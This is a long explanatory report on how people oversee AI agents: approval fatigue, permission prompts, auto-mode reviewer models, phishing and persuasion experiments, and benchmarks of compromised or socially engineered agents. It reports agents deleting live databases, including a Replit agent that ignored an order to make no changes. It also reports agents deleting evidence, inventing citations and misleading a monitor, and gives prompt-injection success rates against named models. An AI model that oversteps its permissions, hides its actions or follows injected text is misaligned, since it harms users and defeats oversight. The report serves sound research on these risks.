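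Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a list of existing resources in a state file. He had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated his running system as if it did not exist, and the agent began to create duplicates. Grigorev noticed, stopped the work and asked the agent to remove the duplicates.

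Grigorev then gave the agent the files from his old computer. The agent put in place the old state file, which listed the live system, and proposed using Terraform's destroy command because that would be cleaner than deleting resources individually. This seemed logical to him, and he let it proceed. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the system, found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his own account and restored the data about a day later.

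Grigorev's errors were forgetting the file and letting the command run. The agent replaced the state file and chose a command that would destroy everything listed in it, without confirming that the list contained only duplicates. Grigorev had given the agent enough access to delete the live system. He had not turned on deletion protection or kept a backup that would survive the command. Afterwards he added both and went back to reviewing Terraform's plans and running destructive commands himself.

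Grigorev blamed himself for the loss, saying he had relied too heavily on the agent. In an earlier case, the investor Jason Lemkin blamed the product. He reported in July 2025 that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his production database after he had told it to make no more changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically. Other developers responded that Lemkin should not have given an agent access to live data at all.

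"User error" describes Grigorev's case more accurately than Lemkin's, because Grigorev's agent told him which command it meant to use and he accepted it, while Lemkin's Replit agent went against an explicit instruction. A barrier against deleting live data would have prevented both losses, whoever was to blame.

### What kinds of error these were

In Reason's terms, Grigorev's forgetting the state file was a lapse, and letting the destroy command run was a mistake. He was following a sensible rule, that Terraform should remove whatever Terraform has created, but the state file now in use described the wrong resources. A list of what the command was about to delete would have been more likely to stop him than another confirmation box.

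The Meta employee probably made a knowledge-based mistake. People ask technical questions when they don't know a rule that applies, which also makes it hard for them to judge the answer. Irregular's choice of name looks like a rule-based mistake, because its engineers followed their usual check, which was too weak.

The open connection is harder to classify. If somebody meant to close it and forgot, that was a lapse, and a checklist could catch it. If somebody left it open because they believed Anthropic wanted it open, that was a mistake, and they could complete a checklist and still confirm the wrong setting. Comparing Anthropic's prompt with the actual environment would expose either error. Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" suggests a mistake, but the published accounts don't establish which it was.

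All of these errors except the approval of the destroy command and the employee's change at Meta were latent failures. Agents are well suited to triggering such failures because they can repeat a task many times. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A human tester who did the same exercises a few dozen times would probably never have reached the real internet this way.

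### Dekker's objection to "human error"

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'* that an investigation should begin with a human error instead of ending with one. He regards the error as a symptom of trouble deeper in the system. People generally do what makes sense to them given what they know, what they are trying to achieve and what they are paying attention to. An investigator who knows the outcome can easily find the moment when someone should have acted differently, but finding it does not explain why the action seemed reasonable at the time.

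Meta's remark that the employee should have checked further is a good example of what worries him. The remark is probably true, but an inquiry that ended there would not explain why an agent could post an unapproved answer on the forum, or why one person acting on it could expose so much data. Explaining Irregular's choice of name as "human oversight" has the same weakness, because it leaves out the short deadlines and the lack of any barrier that would have made a badly chosen name harmless.

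The Anthropic case supports Dekker's advice but differs from the cases he usually describes, in which investigators blame the person and neglect the system. Here, investigators might have blamed a human configuration error and overlooked the models' behaviour. If Anthropic had stopped at the open connection, it would have missed the biased reasoning and its own decision to leave out the training exercises. An inquiry could end just as early if investigators accepted "misalignment", meaning that a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend, as the explanation. Anthropic looked for a root cause of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training but did not find a definitive one.

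Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigator who follows Dekker's approach has to decide where to stop. A long list of contributing conditions can also make responsibility hard to locate, which could widen the accountability gap that Ahmed and colleagues describe, where nobody is clearly answerable for an error caused by AI. A reasonable compromise is to continue until the inquiry reaches something that a named person or organisation can change. In Grigorev's case that point came quickly, because he controlled the agent's permissions and the backups himself. Two or more companies shared control of the evaluations, so each had to examine its own part.

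### Error and social engineering in Verizon's figures

Case studies cannot establish whether mistakes or deception cause more harm overall. The American telecommunications company Verizon publishes an annual Data Breach Investigations Report, which combines cases from security firms, public authorities and other contributors. Verizon defines a breach as an incident in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data, and an error as an unintentional action that directly compromises the security of information, such as sending a file to the wrong person. Its definition of social engineering includes manipulating a person into giving away confidential information.

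The 2025 edition of Verizon's breach report covers 12,195 breaches from the year to October 2024. Verizon classed about 3,400 as social engineering and about 1,450 as errors, a ratio of more than two to one. In the 2024 edition, the counts were much closer, at roughly 3,000 and 2,700. People are unlikely to have become so much more careful in one year. Verizon had linked that edition's high count of errors to new contributors that receive legally required breach notifications, so the ratio depends heavily on who supplies the cases.

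These figures also predate the incidents described here, which would fall into different categories under Verizon's definitions. The exposure at Meta would count as an error if the data reached unauthorised staff. Grigorev's loss would not count as a breach, because nobody obtained the data. The organisations that Anthropic's models entered would record an intrusion from outside, but not the mistake at another company that led to it.

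## How people approve agents' actions in everyday use

Grigorev's agent told him which command it was going to run, and he approved it. A coding agent's user may answer dozens of such requests a day. Most of the evidence on how people answer them comes from coding agents, because the makers can count users' responses and users complain publicly when something goes wrong. The people studied are therefore mostly developers, who should be better able than Ruth to judge whether an action is safe.

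### How often people click "allow"

Claude Code's original settings required users to approve every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system that can do almost anything the user can. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of the prompts, while a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97 per cent. Anthropic does not explain the difference, but the two posts may have counted different users or prompts.

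Anthropic takes the 97 per cent as a sign that many people click by reflex, but a high approval rate may also be appropriate. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the transfers Ruth sees is false. A perfect checker would approve 99.9 per cent, and someone who never looked would approve 100 per cent. Their approval rates would be almost the same, though only the perfect checker would catch any thefts. If fewer than 3 per cent of Claude Code's requests deserve refusal, users who approve 97 per cent are refusing too many. Whether checking is worth Ruth's time also depends on how long a check takes and how much money a theft would lose, and she could use a mathematical model to weigh these.

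Users are willing to refuse requests, and they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents. But a plan is easier to read than a command and can be wrong in many harmless ways, while a command often carries out a plan that the user has already accepted. The gap between 39 per cent for plans and 3 per cent for commands is consistent with users approving commands carelessly, but it would also appear if they judged both kinds of request well.

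### Turning the prompts off

The 97 per cent leaves out every action that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Anthropic adds that 5 per cent allow any command and another 43 per cent allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or of those with a rule, so the proportion of users who let the agent run almost any command could be nearly half or about a quarter. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode with no permission prompts.

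People let agents run without manual approval more often as they gain experience. A study of Anthropic's usage records from February 2026 found that new users let Claude Code do so in about 20 per cent of sessions, The Decoder reports. Blockchain News puts the figure at more than 40 per cent for users who have reached 750 sessions. It also reports that experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, so experienced users may have switched from approving steps to interrupting the agent.

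*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, interprets the trend as growing trust but acknowledges that some users may simply be changing a cautious default to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, and some may have been more willing to let it run from the start.

### Auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 for people who would otherwise turn off permission prompts. Anthropic describes two ways they could already do so. They could confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the machine, which takes effort to maintain and blocks tasks that need the network, or they could use a setting that skips every permission check. Anthropic had reason to worry about the second option. Its internal incident log includes one case where an agent misread an instruction and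 deleted code branches from a remote server, and another where an agent tried to alter the structure of a production database.

In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. It checks shell commands and most other actions, but not file reads, searches and edits inside the project. It reads what the user has written and what the agent proposes to do, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot mislead it. Mythos 5's explanations had misled a monitor in this way when Anthropic examined its hacking tests. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

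The second model wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. It missed about nine (17 per cent) of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but treated something the user said earlier as consent. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for somebody who reviews every action carefully.

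Anthropic's next experiment suggested that few people review so carefully. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the testers caught only six of those it let through.

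The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but even early on they let through about five in six. They may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. They had no code of their own to lose, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was also testing a feature it wanted to promote. On 14 August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, but still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

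### 290 reports of agents misusing files

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is developers' slang for letting an agent run without approval prompts.) Of these reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users report problems with software. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11), a public catalogue of security flaws. The reports cover 13 products, most often Claude Code (97) and OpenAI's Codex (61). They exclude duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

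The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, in which someone had demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They read 100 reports to define labels for impact and cause. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100. They also reviewed its output by hand and refined the definitions as they went.

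In the 207 incidents and exploits, agents most often overwrote files (44 per cent) or deleted them (39 per cent). In the rest, they leaked secrets such as passwords. Among the reports that recorded whether the user could recover, 40 per cent involved some permanent loss. Most users noticed the harm at once, but in 68 per cent of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

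Zhong and colleagues then looked for causes in all 290 reports, some of which had more than one. They found a fault in the model in 168 reports and a fault in the harness in 218. The harness is the program that carries out the model's commands and applies the permission rules. User review was a contributing cause in 105 reports, or 36 per cent.

Of the 105 reports, they labelled 80 "auto-approved", because the user had let actions run without prompts, and 31 "uninformative approval", because the prompt did not show what the command would do. These total 111, so six reports must have both labels. The two problems can easily occur together. For example, one Codex prompt in the study shows a dense script, and the user allows it and asks not to be prompted again about the file-editing command it contains.

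Reading more carefully would not have solved the second problem, because a prompt may not show what a command will do. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code `setup.py` contains. Zhong and colleagues want the file system to hold back an agent's changes and show the user what happened to the files, instead of asking about the command beforehand.

In the 80 auto-approved reports, users had no prompt to misjudge, so the decision that mattered was their earlier one to stop being asked. Zhong and colleagues attribute that decision to fatigue from hundreds of prompts, but people have other reasons. One user of the coding agent Cursor, who may also have been tired of prompts, turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

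Like other incident reports, these give no rates, so they cannot show how risky auto-approval is. The 105 also include weaknesses that had not harmed anyone.

### Why people stop reading

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, grouped their answers into recurring themes, and turned many of those themes into survey questions. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, social media and online communities, so people with strong views on permissions may be over-represented.

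Of the 107 respondents, 47.7 per cent reported reading requests carefully, a third skimmed them and a fifth approved by default. A third of all respondents said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. Requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges got a closer look from 76.6 per cent. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing a job due in three hours.

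Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure instead of trust. They warn against permission systems that learn from past clicks and then approve similar actions on the user's behalf. The importing firm's agents have recorded in their shared memory that Ruth never queries freight charges. She may be satisfied with the charges or may have stopped looking at them.

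The interviews show that some people approve actions for these reasons, but not how many approvals the reasons account for. Fifty-seven per cent of respondents also said they were more likely to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted. The effect of a refusal can also be unclear. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. He could not tell whether it was still within the limits he had meant to set.

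People also check some parts of an agent's work less closely than others. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed developers who use coding agents and kept 203 of 583 submissions, discarding many because the respondents finished too quickly. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. This measure is easy to meet, because the one type might be fairly safe. Still, the result suggests that people who review code carefully don't necessarily take the same care when approving actions. Actions may get less attention because their effects, such as a deleted file or an exposed password, need not appear in the finished code.

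Developers who were aware of security or privacy problems approved agents' actions without close review more often than those who were not. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and face more approval prompts, so the difference does not mean that awareness makes people careless.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used GitHub records rather than self-reports. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of pull requests written by humans fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

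The agents' code may have improved, since their makers updated them during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They argue that the drop in comments is a sign of habit, because reviewers whose trust had grown for good reason would have kept inspecting the code as closely. The drop is weak evidence, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. Stronger evidence is that approval rose with each person's experience but hardly at all with the calendar date, which suggests that the reviewers changed more than the code did. Even so, some reviewers may have learned to give agents better instructions and so received better code.

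### Permission systems in research and in products

Two reviews from 2026 find that researchers and companies have mostly been working on different alternatives to prompts. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security plug-ins as of April. They sorted the methods concerned with what the user wants into five groups.

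| Method | Papers | Products, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on which folders, networks or tools the agent may use | 4 | 16 |
| Approval of actions as they come up | 5 | 15 |
| Written rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| Labels that mark data as trusted or untrusted | 8 | 0 |
| Automatic checks of each action against the user's request | 5 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that academics concentrate on methods that no product uses. Their counts only partly support this, because the most-studied method, written rules, is in two thirds of the products. Their finding that no product checks actions against what the user asked for also looks out of date, because auto mode does this and Anthropic made it a default four months after the count.

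Wang and colleagues also treat the products' reliance on people as evidence that human judgement is more dependable than any automatic substitute. But companies may use prompts because they are easy to build, and Wang and colleagues say the way products currently involve people is broken.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed systems with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The proposals had three aims: little work for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement by ordinary program code that gives the same answer every time. No proposal fully achieved all three. The commercial agents rarely emphasised any of these aims, and tended either to interrupt the user constantly or to hand decisions to an AI reviewer that the user could barely inspect or control. Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance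 in ChatGPT's chat mode.

The products did better in one respect, because they let people change their permissions later, which few of the proposals allow. Because the products' code is closed, Michael and Roesner had to infer how the products enforce their rules. Both reviews compare designs rather than results, so randomised trials are still needed to show which design leads people to refuse more harmful actions.

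### Does supervising agents erode the skill it requires?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people who supervise agents gradually lose the abilities they need to supervise them. The idea goes back to "Ironies of automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on industrial process control. As a machine takes over more of a job, the operator gets less practice at it and knows less about what is going on. The operator still has to step in when the machine fails, which is often when the job is hardest.

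Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents. A supervisor has to judge each step as an expert would, keep track of a changing plan and foresee side effects, while doing their own work. Agents produce more material than anyone can read, so supervisors use shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. They then do less of the underlying work themselves and become worse at spotting faults. If developers use the resulting approvals as training data, agents may also learn to produce work that supervisors will approve without checking carefully.

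Much of the evidence for lost skill comes from settings other than approving agents' actions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on older automation and on people who use AI for writing or analysis, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Writing an essay with help is a different task from checking a transfer, as Ruth does. The examples of shortcuts and some of the complaints about dull work do come from developers who supervise coding agents, but they describe what people do and feel, not whether they have lost skill.

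The studies that observed supervision directly are more relevant, but they didn't measure whether supervisors lose skill over time. Yu and colleagues recorded approvals and comments, not whether reviewers had become worse at finding faults. Anthropic's testers did worse within a single session, which a night's sleep might reverse. Salerno and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Balepur and colleagues in which students who used coding agents understood the code less well, but that concerns one piece of code rather than a skill lost over months. To test the argument, researchers would have to measure how well supervisors do the task unaided before and after a long period of supervising, and compare them with people who had kept doing the work themselves.

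Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. However, experienced Claude Code users interrupt it more often, which suggests that at least some people are adapting. Another objection they answer is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They think these would help, but reading them takes attention that supervisors are short of, and an explanation can make people trust a wrong answer more.

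Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies for both developers and employers. Developers could have an agent ask for a person's own view before showing its recommendation, or group related actions so that the person can judge them together. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the task without AI, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. They could also plant known errors and see who catches them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that reviewers may aim to score well on whatever is measured. For example, a reviewer judged by time spent can leave a prompt open while doing something else. Most of the remedies come from research in other fields, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on people supervising agents. Some also need more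 staff than Ruth's firm has.

### The missing count of harmful approvals

No source here establishes how many harmful actions people have approved. Usage records show how people answered each prompt but not whether the action was harmful. The command in Anthropic's experiment was certainly dangerous, but the researchers had planted it, so the fact that 86 per cent of testers allowed it doesn't show how often such commands appear in ordinary work.

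Anthropic came closest with a sample of real sessions from May and June 2026, all flagged for review by its safety systems and all from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. A model graded any harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode, an action the user had not explicitly requested did harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

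Those figures apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say what share of all sessions it flagged. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Even in a session with manual approval, one of the user's standing rules may have let the harmful action through without anyone clicking "allow".

A company could get a better estimate by having independent experts judge a random sample of approved actions. The sample would have to be large. If one approved action in 10,000 were harmful, the experts would need to examine 10,000 actions, on average, to find one.

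## Experiments on deceiving people and the agents that act for them

Experimenters can plant a deception, so unlike someone reading usage records, they know what a person or an agent should have refused. In some experiments, an AI model tries to deceive or persuade a person. In others, a compromised agent misleads its own user, or an outsider writes to an agent and tries to talk it into handing over money or secrets.

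### Phishing emails written by AI

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent phishing emails to 101 people, recruited mainly around universities and randomly divided into four groups. In the group that received an adapted piece of ordinary spam, 12 per cent clicked the link. The figure was 54 per cent for an email written by human experts, 54 per cent for emails from an AI tool that researched each recipient online and wrote to them without human help, and 56 per cent when a person could correct the tool's work.

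With about 25 people in a group, a rate of 54 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, so the AI could have been much better or worse than the experts without the difference showing in the results. The experts also wrote one message for their whole group, while the AI tailored each email, so the emails differed in more than authorship. The gap between 12 and 54 per cent shows the advantage of a relevant message over a generic one, whoever writes it. The finding on cost is more reliable. Researching and writing to one person by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes, and the automated process cost about four US cents.

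The recruits had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, and nobody had mentioned phishing. They therefore expected relevant offers from strangers, which may have raised the click rates in every group. But 41 of the 101 neither clicked nor claimed their reward within a week, so some may never have opened the email. The link led only to a survey, and a person who clicks a link might still refuse to type in a password.

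*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tests phishing emails without sending them to the people they target. One group of volunteers rated how suspicious three AI-written phishing emails seemed, and another group rated three real phishing emails. Each group also rated two harmless emails. These ratings can show whether AI-written phishing emails look more plausible than real ones, but not how many people would act on them. Other researchers avoid the ethical problem of deceiving people by having language models play the victims.

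### AI against debaters and fundraisers

A much larger set of experiments tested conversations instead of single emails. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

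Ordinary members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points relative to the control group, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After further coaching, including practice against the AI that had outperformed them, they moved opinions by 9.7 points.

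The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinions moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

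In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. Among the people who could be surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. The fading matters a great deal to a political campaign, but it would not help Ruth, whose money leaves the account within minutes of her being convinced.

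### Why persuasion is not deception

Persuasion changes what people think or do, sometimes using only true statements, whereas deception gives them a false belief. Accurate facts about a charity can persuade a donor. The fake update that deceived Saayman, the axios maintainer, involved no argument. A model that wins debates may therefore be no better than an ordinary criminal at faking a supplier's letter.

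The two also call for different defences. If an email gives Ruth a false account number, she can telephone the supplier to check it, but she can't find out whether a policy on housing or immigration is right by making a telephone call.

The conversations provide some evidence about deception because the persuaders made both true and false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. However, the listeners had little to lose by believing a false claim about policy, and they might have checked more carefully if their savings had depended on it.

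### HAT-Lab and the compromised agent

In agent-mediated deception, the false information comes from an assistant the user has chosen. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, built a platform called HAT-Lab to test whether users notice. They recruited 329 people online and kept 303 after excluding those who rushed, ignored instructions or gave poor answers. Nine in ten had at least a bachelor's degree, and 39 per cent worked in IT or another technical field. Each person did three of nine tasks with an agent's help, in a session of about 40 minutes.

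| What the user asked for | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Cover letters for a job application | Inserted an odd spelling |
| The best of several job applicants | Favoured one on false grounds |
| A medical report | Overstated a patient's depression score |
| An assessment of a programmer's code | Gave a flawed assessment |
| An answer with web sources | Stopped searching and invented citations |
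| A suitable software library | Recommended a malicious package |
| A health appointment and a flight | Put medical details in the flight booking |
| Replies to email | Sent personal data to an outsider and deleted the evidence |
| The best transport option | Inflated a competitor's price |

The tasks differed greatly in potential harm, since an odd spelling does little damage but a false depression score could affect someone's treatment. The medical details reached the airline because the agent failed to keep two errands separate, so that case is closer to a software fault than to an attack. The email agent removed the traces of its actions, so even a careful user may have had little to notice.

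Li and colleagues used a questionnaire for each task to ask people whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. They counted "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving the attack, then read the written explanations to see who had understood what was wrong. Among people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, the perception rate was 8.6 per cent, and 2.7 per cent identified the attack correctly. Across all conditions, including those with stronger warnings, the perception rate was 14.1 per cent.

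Li and colleagues present the 8.6 per cent as a share of participants, but they also class 85 of the 303, or 28 per cent, as having perceived an attack. The figures could both be right if the lower rates are shares of tasks, since someone who noticed one attack in three would be one of the 85 but would add only one detection across three tasks. The paper also reports inconsistent sizes for the three warning conditions, with 101, 103 and 99 people in the method but 183, 60 and 60 in the results. Only the second set fits the overall rate of 14.1 per cent.

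Every task contained an attack or a fault, so the study could not measure how often people would have called honest output questionable. It also measured what people noticed, not whether they would have acted on the result. Someone might notice nothing and still reject the recommended job applicant for other reasons.

The published sample of the questionnaire asks what the person noticed, then discloses that somebody had manipulated the material. The paper leaves unclear when participants saw this disclosure, but anyone who read it after the first task had good reason to be suspicious during the next two.

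### Six ways of missing the attack

Li and colleagues used participants' comments to identify six patterns of thought behind the failures. In task-focused tunnelling, people concentrate so hard on the job that they have no attention left for security. Only 24 per cent of those shown the opening disclaimer noticed it. In partial verification, people check the first few results and trust the rest. One student wrote that if the first few matched, "I trusted the bot".

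Utility override means accepting a known risk because the agent is so useful. Algorithmic adherence means assuming that an agent that performs well must also be safe. Vigilance degradation means becoming less careful after good experiences. One teacher used to think AI output needed double or triple checking but found that "this was just fine". In the last pattern, transparency preference, people take a warning as a sign of a well-made system and trust the system more, which is a problem for anyone designing warnings.

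Li and colleagues believe these patterns reinforce one another, so that a user who finds the agent useful checks less, sees no harm and finally hands over all judgement. This is plausible, but comments from different people after a 40-minute session can't show that any one person went through those stages.

People who said afterwards that they had trusted the agent's output little during a task had a perception rate of 23 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for those who trusted it more. This doesn't establish that distrust protects people, because noticing something odd would lower their trust. Trust ratings taken before the experiment avoid that problem. The 85 people who noticed an attack had slightly lower initial ratings on average, but there was no difference in perception rates between the groups with low and high initial trust.

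### When experts did worse

Technical professionals noticed fewer attacks than other participants in all three warning conditions. With only the disclaimer, their detection rate was 6.8 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for the others. The difference was larger when the agent recommended a malicious software package, which none of the professionals and 8.1 per cent of the others noticed. When the agent assessed a programmer's code, the rates were 9.1 per cent for professionals and 13.5 per cent for the others.

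Li and colleagues call this the expert's paradox. They argue that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of an agent's output but assume that the agent arrived at it honestly. A skilled programmer might confirm that a suggested package does what they need without asking where the suggestion came from.

The evidence for a general paradox is weak. The overall gap of about three points could easily be chance in groups of 69 and 114 people. The researchers also gave the software and medical tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, so the professionals' overall rate partly reflects which tasks they did. Comparisons within one task avoid this problem but involve even fewer people. The difference by education is firmer. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate had a perception rate of 4.6 per cent, against 10.7 per cent for the rest, but a higher degree is not the same as expertise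 in the task. Technical knowledge clearly didn't protect people here, whatever the size of the gap.

### HAT-Lab's three warnings

Each participant saw one kind of warning. The perception rate was 8.6 per cent with a single disclaimer at the start, 20 per cent with a small reminder beside every reply from the agent, and 25 per cent with an alert that interrupted users when the output was suspicious and that they had to acknowledge. Every group had a warning, so it is unclear whether the disclaimer had any effect.

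The alert helped most where people could check the output easily. With the cover letters, perception rose from 6.3 per cent under the disclaimer to 40 per cent, and with the web answers from 9.8 to 50 per cent. With the transport prices it rose only from 7.9 to 15 per cent, and with the email agent from 9.3 to 15. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning has to interrupt people and leave them with a check they can do easily. It would help Ruth more to see the old and new account numbers side by side than to read "this payment may be suspicious".

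The improvement is hard to interpret, because people who received the alert were told that something was wrong and then asked in the questionnaire whether they had noticed anything wrong. Some may have just reported the alert. Even so, most people who received one said they hadn't noticed anything wrong. Alerts would also be harder to get right in ordinary use, where a program would first have to detect the suspicious output, and each false alarm would give people another reason to ignore the next one.

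Participants who missed an attack despite the reminders or alerts often came away trusting agents more. One explained that the alerts had "improved my overall sense of safety". A warning that people don't act on could therefore leave them worse off, though the study did not follow participants' later behaviour.

More than 90 per cent of the people who noticed an attack under the two stronger warnings said they would be more cautious in future. Li and colleagues take this as support for training people with simulated attacks. But people who notice attacks may have been more cautious to begin with, and they answered just after the experiment had shown them the danger. Another reason for doubt is that the medical task had a perception rate of only 7.3 per cent, even though participants rated it the most dangerous.

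### SEA, where the attacker can only send messages

If an agent can read Tom's letters and pay his bills by itself, an attacker may not need to deceive Ruth. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an outsider can manipulate such an agent through conversation. SEA, short for Social Engineering Attack Benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models.

The agent works for an invented user in a simulated world of more than 30 applications, including payment services, a contact list and a password manager. The attacker, also a language model, can only send messages from outside. It can't change the agent's instructions or tamper with what the applications return. An attack succeeds only if the agent takes an action that loses money or reveals sensitive information.

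The 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, have four levels of difficulty. At the first two levels, the agent can check the attacker's story, for example by calling a relative, who will truthfully deny it. At the third level, the attacker knows more about the user and the agent can't reach anyone. At the fourth level, accomplices answer the agent's questions and confirm the lie.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. In the last column, the attacker's messages also contained text meant to act as instructions to the agent, a form of prompt injection.

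| Model running the agent | Chinese | English | Chinese, with prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9 | not tested | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1 | 43.1 | 68.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0 | 40.6 | 15.6 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2 | 50.0 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5 | 38.8 | 48.8 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 58.1 | 39.4 | 70.6 |
| GLM-5 | 61.8 | 53.7 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0 | 72.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6 | 75.0 | 76.9 |
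| Seed-2.0 | 79.4 | 94.4 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3 | 90.0 | 86.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt | 0.6 | 16.3 | 45.0 |
| GLM-5 with a safety prompt | 36.9 | 35.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B with special training | 38.8 | 41.3 | 51.3 |

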